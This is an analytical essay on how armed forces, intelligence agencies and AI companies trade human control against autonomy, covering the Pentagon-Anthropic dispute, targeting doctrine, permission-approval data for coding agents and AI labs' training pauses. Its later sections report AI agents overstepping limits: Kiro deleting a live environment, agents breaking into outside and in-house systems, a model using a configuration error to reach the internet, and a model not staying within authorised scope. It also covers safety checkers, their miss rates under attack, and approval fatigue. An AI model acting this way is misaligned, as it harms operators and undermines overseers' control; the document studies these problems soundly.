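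Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly 1,000 trainee officers at Australia's national defence academy. Most were unwilling to deploy alongside robots that could decide on their own to kill, but they were more willing when people kept more control. The trainees were young, had just begun training and had never had to choose between using such a robot and losing a battle. But they will command units in the 2030s and 2040s, when armies may have far more capable systems.

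Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in 2023. He varied how the military would use an AI-enabled weapon and how closely people would supervise it. Officers tended to trust the weapon more when a person oversaw it, but some supported using AI that they said they didn't trust. An officer can consistently hold both views if he expects the enemy to use AI too and thinks a weapon he distrusts is better than none. Eisenhower reasoned similarly about his commanders.

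That result matters more here than the general preference for supervision, because it means an officer's distrust of a machine is a poor guide to whether he would vote to buy it. These surveys covered hypothetical weapons and were conducted mostly in countries whose armed forces teach the laws of war and tolerate some disagreement. We can't infer from them what a Russian colonel would want, or what any of the respondents would do in the third year of a war they were losing.

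### Why the record may look better than it was

Armed forces hide their failures of control, so the known cases are probably not typical. Blair's claim about the zeros became public about 30 years after he left the launch centre, and Americans learned about Perimeter only after the Cold War. Some cases of restraint may also be unknown, because armed forces rarely announce that they decided not to build something, but they have more reason to hide a near-disaster than a sensible decision.

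A worse problem is that nobody could have written a history of the cases that ended in nuclear war. Podvig points out that although past accidents didn't lead to the worst outcome, a future one could. If the chance of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still be about 45%. Surviving that long is therefore good evidence against a risk of 10% a year, but it hardly distinguishes a careful system from a lucky one with a 1% risk.

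The machines were also much simpler than a superintelligent agent, and a locked warhead doesn't try to unlock itself. Engineers later designed locks that would disable the weapon if someone entered too many wrong codes or tried to bypass the lock, and they could test this by attacking the lock themselves. Crews and commanders got around nuclear safeguards because they found them inconvenient. Safeguards might also get in a superintelligent agent's way, and it could look for a way past them much faster than Strategic Air Command did.

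The armed forces also had time to correct their mistakes. It took fifteen years after Kennedy's order to install panels that made Minuteman crews wait for a code from outside, but the missile changed slowly enough in those years that the same kind of lock still made sense.

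## What armed forces and intelligence agencies ask for now

AI models change much faster than missiles did, and in 2026 the Pentagon kept rewriting its rules for them. Its leaders want AI that spends less time waiting for officials before it acts. They also insist that no company may limit how commanders use it. They may be insisting on this to get autonomous weapons, or to ensure that the military rather than a company gives the orders.

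### Any lawful use

In his 9 January memo promising an "AI-first" force, Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. No US law bans autonomous weapons, so the clause covers them. In a speech at SpaceX the same month, quoted by KJZZ, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The contract clause is better evidence of what Hegseth wants than his statement is, because officials have to follow the clause and one supplier refused to sign. Taken literally, the statement means he would accept AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend if he could have it sooner. But he was complaining about committees that take months or years, and "imperfect" could describe anything from a clumsy summary to a drone that attacks its own side.

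### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic's terms let the agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer networks, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model.

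In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. On 24 February Hegseth told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use a Korean War-era law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

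Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued over both designations.

The courts disagreed with each other. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that Anthropic could train its contractual limits into the model, so that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for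 sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds in restrictions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery. The majority still thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates.

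Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request and called the designation a pretext (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

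The majority worries about the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma, the requirement that weapons always work when properly ordered. A commander who has built a missile defence around a model must not discover during an attack that its maker trained it to refuse. The Joint Chiefs objected to coded locks on nuclear weapons for much the same reason.

But the Pentagon has been much less strict about predictability in general. At a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough to exclude Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Every vendor's model is unpredictable, though, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". The Pentagon kept buying the others. So it will accept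 a system it can't fully predict, but not one whose maker keeps a say in how it is used. This counts against Horowitz's argument that armed forces avoid weapons that might not do what commanders want.

### A doctrine for faster wars

In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine but did not announce it. Bloomberg journalists read the document, and NDTV published their report. The doctrine says people now start each action, an arrangement it describes as keeping a person in the loop. It predicts a move to systems in which AI starts the action and people monitor it. It also says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

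This official document makes Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument that the enemy may leave commanders no choice but to hand the decision to autonomous systems. It doesn't claim that these systems would choose better targets or that commanders want to give up the decision. The sentence appears in a chapter about the future, and the word "may" doesn't commit anyone to buying such systems.

Elsewhere the same writers warn against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and in an appendix on the history of automated targeting they add that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area whatever tools they use. The doctrine also has new material on avoiding civilian harm. The Pentagon had recently announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, though it isn't clear whether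 the writers had that war in mind. They say that AI decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines but don't provide any.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with Patriot and Phalanx, which do both on their automatic settings, unless the official didn't count their older software as AI. The doctrine is a better guide than the official's statement to what officers are allowed to do.

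### What the president means by control

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It orders them to adopt AI faster and to make sure it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". They must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system their people depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

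The new White House memo on AI explicitly calls for control over AI and tells agencies to prioritize research on it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) presents the memo as a removal of safeguards. The memo does cancel President Biden's memorandum on the same subject and the accompanying guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to take people out of nuclear decisions, though that principle survives in law.

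The memo defines "controllability" as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action", which doesn't require anyone to approve what the system does. Suppose an officer watches 50 drones and can recall them within 30 seconds, and each drone attacks 20 seconds after it chooses a target. If their software mistakes ambulances for army trucks, he can't save the first ambulance, but he can recall the drones before they find many more. He arguably has control by the memo's definition. A person on the loop is enough to meet it, and perhaps so is someone who only deals with the results afterwards.

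"Steerability" is more ambitious. The memo defines it as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Nobody can yet guarantee it, so a department that bought only models with proven steerability could buy very few.

The memo gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and required him to review it every year after that. Between 2012 and 2025 the department made only one major revision, in 2023. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, explains in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the revised version requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each attack. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker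 questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the rules are also meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within a limited area, and allow people to stop an attack.

In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote that the update could radically change American policy. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The update may be late, or officials may have changed the rules privately, as they did with the targeting doctrine.

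Some of the rules that the Pentagon did publish speed up purchases without changing decisions to fire. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September on weapons against drones. Commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, and lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of getting the information they need. The order doesn't change the rules for operating the weapons. The department's software rules, in force since the same month, are stricter than either the memo or the doctrine. According to MeriTalk, programmers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and are fully accountable for it. The Pentagon may be stricter here partly because programmers, unlike troops under fire, can spend a day checking code.

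### Where the money and staff go

When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he listed "superintelligence" among the things that had already made precise strikes cheap, so he can't have meant AI that nobody has built yet. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", according to a memo of 30 November quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The mission doesn't mention any change in who approves an attack.

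The memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component.

So far the command has plans and a small staff but no large budget of its own. According to Greenberg Traurig, most of the money for buying autonomous systems will stay with the Army, Navy and Air Force. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with a separate budget line, but the House had not included one in its version of the defence bill. According to the November memo to Hegseth's staff, he can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

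The Pentagon's earlier spending plans show more clearly what it buys. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in its 2026 budget, the first with a separate category for it. About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, including ones that people pilot remotely, and about $1.2 billion was for software and other technology shared between systems. Most of the "autonomy" money was therefore for taking people out of vehicles. The Army's plans for the next two years include autonomous boats to carry supplies and autonomous machines to clear obstacles, which raise few questions about killing. They also include "autonomous fires", which might choose targets.

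Much less is going to the people who would check these systems. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division has over 100 projects for each of its three staff. In an October review, the GAO recommended that the department fix the shortage. The department agreed, but it was unlikely to fill the vacancies and had not acted by 22 October. In 2025 Hegseth also cut about half the staff of the office that independently tests weapons.

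The GAO did find that most of the ten project teams had taken at least first steps towards following the department's guidelines, and some projects were still at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the guidelines come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding. But an armed force that wanted to be sure of its control over AI would spend more on checking whether it has that control.

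### Autonomous weapons or nobody else's veto

Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic fits a wish for undivided authority better than a wish mainly for autonomous weapons. He didn't need to fight Anthropic for those weapons, because the 2023 directive already lets the Pentagon develop them after a senior review, and he had other vendors. His contract clause applies to AI of every kind, and the dispute was about surveillance as well as weapons. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, welcomed the September ruling by writing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

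OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon just as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The contract wording it published allows all lawful purposes but bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where the law or department policy requires human control. So the Pentagon will sign a limit on autonomy if it can change the policy the limit depends on. That suggests it was defending its authority, but it also means the limit binds the department only as long as its leaders want it to.

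Hegseth also gave up a model he had just praised when he refused Anthropic's terms, because he wanted full authority over its use. That sacrifice makes the refusal better evidence of what he wants than his speeches are. It was smaller than it looks, though, because the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, in August. Judge Lin offers a different explanation, that officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised them. If she is right, we can learn more about politics than about weapons from the refusal.

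Most plausibly, the Pentagon's leaders want to keep the option of autonomous weapons open. The doctrine holds that these weapons may become necessary, and keeping the option open means leaders don't have to decide in peacetime whether they would use them. James Miller's point about desperate rulers applies here, because a department that accepts only limits it can lift by itself is most likely to lift them when it is losing, which is also when it has the least time to check what the weapon will do.

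Under none of these readings is the Pentagon asking for a machine that its own commanders can't stop. The revised directive should show how much autonomy the department would accept. If it still requires commanders to be able to confine and terminate an attack, the dispute was mostly about who holds the veto, but if it drops those requirements, the Pentagon wants the autonomy itself.

### Intelligence agencies

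NSPM-11 gives American intelligence agencies 120 days to update how they buy AI, so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. It also orders a classified annex, which might contain the most important rules. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the White House wants to protect these systems from foreign theft and manipulation as well as speed up their use.

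Most intelligence work is reading and judging, which suits advisory AI. In 2023 the CIA said it was building a chatbot to help analysts search public information and trace claims to their sources. In 2020 researchers at RUSI, a London think tank, studied possible uses of AI for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and found none in which it could replace human judgment. The study predates AI agents, but its finding still holds for many reports. For example, an analyst with a week to judge whether a general is losing influence gains little from an AI that publishes its assessment without her review.

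Intelligence agencies also know better than most buyers how a supplier can spy on its customers. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA ran the company with West German intelligence at first and alone from the 1990s. An AI agent with access to an agency's files would be far more useful to an enemy than a cipher machine, because an enemy who altered the agent could make it search for secrets as well as pass them on. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to run AI on their own computers and to give each AI agent only the files it needs.

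Some of their leaders also worry about the systems. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2025 that his agency was considering future risks from autonomous AI that might evade human oversight. In December the NSA, which intercepts communications for the United States, joined allied agencies in advising operators of power plants and other infrastructure to keep people responsible for safety when they use AI. Both were speaking mainly about threats to others, and neither described its own secret operations.

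Hacking gives intelligence agencies a reason to want autonomous software. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm had to find its target and act without further instructions, as a drone must when the enemy jams its link. Even where a connection exists, a defender might notice messages sent over it, so an agency can have a reason not to use it.

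The makers of Stuxnet evidently wanted to limit its effects. The worm did damage only when it found the particular industrial equipment that Natanz used, and it stopped spreading after a set date in 2012. Even so, it reached about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, and researchers found it in 2010. The limits on its damage held, but the operation lost its secrecy because the limits on its spread failed.

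Russian military intelligence was much less careful to limit NotPetya, a similar autonomous worm that it released through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017. The worm wrecked computers at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Russia's own state oil company also reported an attack. The intelligence agency apparently expected others to bear the losses, and because it denied responsibility, hardly any victims could make it pay.

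Deniability can make an intelligence agency more or less willing to let AI agents choose their own methods. An official who tells an AI only to learn what a foreign minister is planning leaves no record of having ordered a burglary or a bribe. But US law requires the president to approve each covert action in writing, so an agent that devised a new one could cause the CIA to break the law. An agency in a country without such a rule would face less legal risk at home. The victim may still retaliate against the state he suspects, whether a person or an AI chose the method.

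### Israel, Ukraine and Britain

Israel's army offers the clearest example of how little checking a person in the loop may do. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied that a machine identified militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts, who must check each target independently.

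At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. Spending an hour on each would have taken 250 officers roughly a month. The army had called up some 300,000 reservists and could have found that many officers, though perhaps not with the right training. If Abraham's sources are right, the army saved a modest amount of labour by giving up most of the protection approval was supposed to provide. It still formally required approval, so the change would not have appeared in its written rules.

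Ukraine's official policy leaves the decision to strike with a person, but the people in charge expect that to change. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026, told the Associated Press three years earlier, when he was already a minister, that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Ukraine was under attack by a larger army, and jamming has since added to its reasons for wanting such drones.

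Britain once came unusually close to saying whether its armed forces would want very capable autonomous AI. In a 2017 publication, the defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight. That almost describes a captain under mission command. The ministry said it had no intention of developing such weapons. But no machine could do this at the time, so Britain gave up nothing by making that promise, and it remained free to build simpler weapons that other countries would call autonomous.

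In 2023 a House of Lords committee complained that the British government had no working definition of autonomous weapons. Current British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A sailor who approves each shot would meet that requirement, and an officer who set the rules for an air-defence gun that morning might too. Ministers have promised £1 billion for a network to link sensors and weapons by 2027, so that British forces can find and strike targets faster.

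### China and Russia

China's leaders have the strongest institutional reason to want both initiative and obedience. Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" war, in which AI speeds up decisions throughout the force. Party newspapers have complained for years that some officers can't assess a situation or make a decision without help from their superiors. But the army belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state, and political commissars share authority with unit commanders. Xi Jinping has removed many of his most senior generals since 2023.

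China's leaders therefore have the same motive for buying obedient machines as other rulers who fear a coup, and the same reasons to distrust them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found in 2024 that Chinese defence experts worried a great deal that military AI might be unreliable and could make a crisis worse. But the experts were writing in journals open to foreigners, and party officials decide what China buys.

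Since 2018, China has supported a ban at the UN on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. To meet its definition, a weapon must operate without human control throughout, be impossible to stop once it starts, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn beyond what people expect of it. Almost no general would order a weapon like that. China can therefore support the ban and still build drones that choose their own targets, as long as somebody can switch them off.

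Russia opposes any new treaty on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats accept that people should keep control of these weapons, but want each state to decide how. In November 2025 Russia created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. Its government has fewer recruits than it would like and little fear of courts or a free press. If its drones now choose their own targets over Ukrainian cities, as Ukrainian commanders concluded in July, Russia has already accepted some loss of control where the people at risk are not Russian.

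### The talks on a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 in a formal group under a treaty on conventional weapons. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026 on possible elements of an agreement. More than 120 states want binding rules. Many of them favour a ban on autonomous weapons that people can't adequately control and limits on other autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single state, such as the United States, Russia, Israel or India, can block a text.

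In late 2025 over 150 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. In February 2026 about a third of the countries at a summit in Spain endorsed principles for military AI, which included human responsibility for weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign, although both countries insist on these principles in their own armed forces.

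Their refusal resembles Hegseth's refusal of Anthropic's terms. A government can reject a treaty because it wants weapons that the treaty would ban, or because it doesn't trust its rivals to obey and dislikes having foreigners judge its forces. The votes of states that couldn't build such weapons are even weaker evidence, because they would lose nothing under a ban, and it would restrain armies they might one day have to fight.

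## What companies do with AI agents now

Companies leave a better record than governments of how much freedom they give AI, because their software logs what people approve. Companies that buy agents mostly want finished work, while those that build them can also use them to develop the next model, and so gain much more from agents that need little supervision.

### How widely buyers use agents

For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among those at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation had moved beyond pilots and was scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Scaling was less common in any single part of the business. According to the survey figures cited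 in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

Four in five respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. These figures fit poorly with Hendrycks's prediction that firms which automate more will pull ahead and force the rest to follow. They don't refute it, because a firm may need AI just to avoid falling behind, and profits may come late, as they did with electricity. But they offer little evidence that managers who insist on approving their agents' work are losing to rivals who don't.

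About 6% of survey respondents credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's profit and call its value significant. In most parts of the business, they are more than three times as likely as other respondents to have scaled up agents. They are also more likely to have decided when a person must check AI's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised actions. The group has only 92 people, all assessing their own organisations, so the survey can't show that these practices caused the profits. But it doesn't support the idea that firms succeed with agents by dropping human checks.

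Both caution and cost limit use. One respondent in five said that running costs had made their organisation use less AI than it otherwise would.

### The work they hand over

The most detailed public data on permissions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the model. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Some human involvement was apparent in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

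Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Checking that computer systems were running properly scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Firms seem to give agents the most freedom where mistakes do little harm, as the start-up founder who argued with Sotala would have expected. Trading cryptocurrency fits this pattern less well. It scored only 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. That risk score seems low for something that can lose money in seconds, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

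People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have many more steps to approve, and buyers seem to give up step-by-step approval where it would take the most time. A careful buyer might be expected to supervise complex tasks more closely, though complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous.

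Anthropic acknowledges that it has data only on its own customers and can't tell whether somebody checks the result later. It also sampled individual actions, so a long coding job with hundreds of steps counts for more than a short job in another field.

### Trust that grows with use

Anthropic can follow users of its coding agent, Claude Code, over time. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

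Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of its work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. In many of their sessions, experienced users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic's own staff show a similar trend. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

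This looks a lot like Sotala's junior employee, who gets more responsibility as managers come to trust him, and the rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still watching. But the study followed only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been bolder from the start. Some users may also have disliked the default setting and taken a while to change it.

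A bigger difficulty is that a manager promotes a junior employee because he has done well, but these data don't distinguish users who have learned which actions are safe from users who have got tired of reading the requests.

### When approval becomes a habit

Later figures suggest that users often let agents act without asking because they are tired of approving requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

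Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate could still be sensible. To test whether people refuse the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through, one ordinary request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

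Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated checker, a separate classifier that reviews each action before the agent takes it. The checker blocked 937, or 89%, and missed 116. People caught only six of those 116, so a firm that used both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than with the checker alone. This is a small, real example of the director's situation, in which her review stops being worthwhile because she misses the same mistakes as the machine.

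The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so engineers protecting a company's live systems would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers who spend less time approving actions can use its agent more. Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

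People pay much more attention when an agent asks them about a plan. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind, but they show people still using their judgement about what to do long after they have stopped judging each step. Drexler expects leaders to do the same, choosing between options and leaving the details to machines.

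In August, Anthropic made the checker the default for individual users and small teams. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent resumes asking for approval. Large corporate customers had to turn the checker on themselves at first, so that their administrators had time to review the change, and they can switch it off for all their users. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

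Some firms adopted the checker to regain control. Gusto, a payroll company, did so because engineers who were tired of approving requests had started to bypass the checks altogether. Since mid-May the checker has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Gusto formally gave people a smaller role in approvals, but it probably has more control than it did before. It now depends, however, on a check that Anthropic designed. When the safety firm Apollo Research attacked the checker with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

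### An outage at Amazon

Amazon added a person to the process after a failure involving Kiro, its own coding agent. In December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro change a live system. The Financial Times reported two months later that Kiro had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. A service that shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud went down for 13 hours in part of China.

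Amazon blamed its access settings. Its agent, Kiro, normally requires approval before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. Amazon said a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. Afterwards, it kept the agent but required a colleague's review before anyone got access to live systems.

Gusto and Amazon changed their use of human approval in opposite directions, but for compatible reasons. An engineer may be asked to approve hundreds of commands a day and soon stops reading the requests, but requests for access to a live system are rare enough that a colleague can think about each one. Both companies kept agents that act and changed the controls around them, rather than choosing between an adviser and a free agent. That is closer to the third view of what buyers want than to the founder's.

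### Why builders want more

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it would work under human supervision, and Fortune (2026) reports that it would be able to set its own research questions. It could do both, but for now OpenAI's people still choose the questions. In August, very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, and people decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

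In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work, so "leads" doesn't mean full autonomy. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, which is imprecise because even people who worked on a project might disagree about who led it. Still, the increase is large enough that the result is hard to dismiss entirely.

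METR, an outside group, also found that development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, based partly on benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

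If those staff are right that AI makes their part of the work 12 times as fast, but the whole laboratory goes only twice as fast, then the steps AI doesn't speed up originally took about 45% of the time and now take about 90%. This is a rough illustration, since staff had that model for a short time and the benchmark scores cover a year. But it shows why a builder wants its agents to be more autonomous as they improve. Some of the slow steps are experiments that can't be hurried. Others are work done by people, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic.

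A company that buys AI agents is under little pressure to remove its reviewers while its rivals are struggling to profit from agents. But a company that builds AI may get its next model sooner if it removes a reviewer, and that model may speed up work on the one after it. AI builders therefore have the strongest reason of any company to want AI that works without approval.

### What the pauses cost

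AI developers have also slowed their own work to keep control of their agents, most visibly after agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also compromised its own research systems, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks after that, it did no reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release.

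In August OpenAI restricted Astra, its most advanced model, because of evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by 59.2% the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the drop. Restricting Astra was a real sacrifice because it delayed the model OpenAI most wanted to improve, but by these figures, OpenAI's total computing in the work it analysed fell by only about 2%.

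The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. Training restarted on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

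OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost it more. It had planned to start selling the model in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision under 28 September and says that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. This is the best evidence that a builder wants obedience as well as capability, because OpenAI held back a more capable product for exceeding its authority.

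OpenAI had commercial reasons too. After the summer's incidents, a model that broke into a customer's systems would have brought ruinous publicity, and the company could go on selling its other models. But those reasons are further evidence that buyers want obedient agents, because if OpenAI expected a disobedient one to lose it business, it must have thought that customers wouldn't want it.

Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. In November it went further, without a new incident to prompt it, and delayed pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety projects.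 Such people are scarce and rivals would hire them at once, so moving them is a bigger sacrifice than making a promise. Anthropic announced these measures 11 days after a record share offering, which risked disappointing new shareholders, although it had already received their $81 billion.

A company that withholds its best model from customers loses less control over its position than it seems to, because it can still use that model to build the next one. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, but METR found that unreleased models were behind the acceleration inside the company. Withholding models therefore leaves the most capable agents with the firms that have the strongest reason to trust them too soon.

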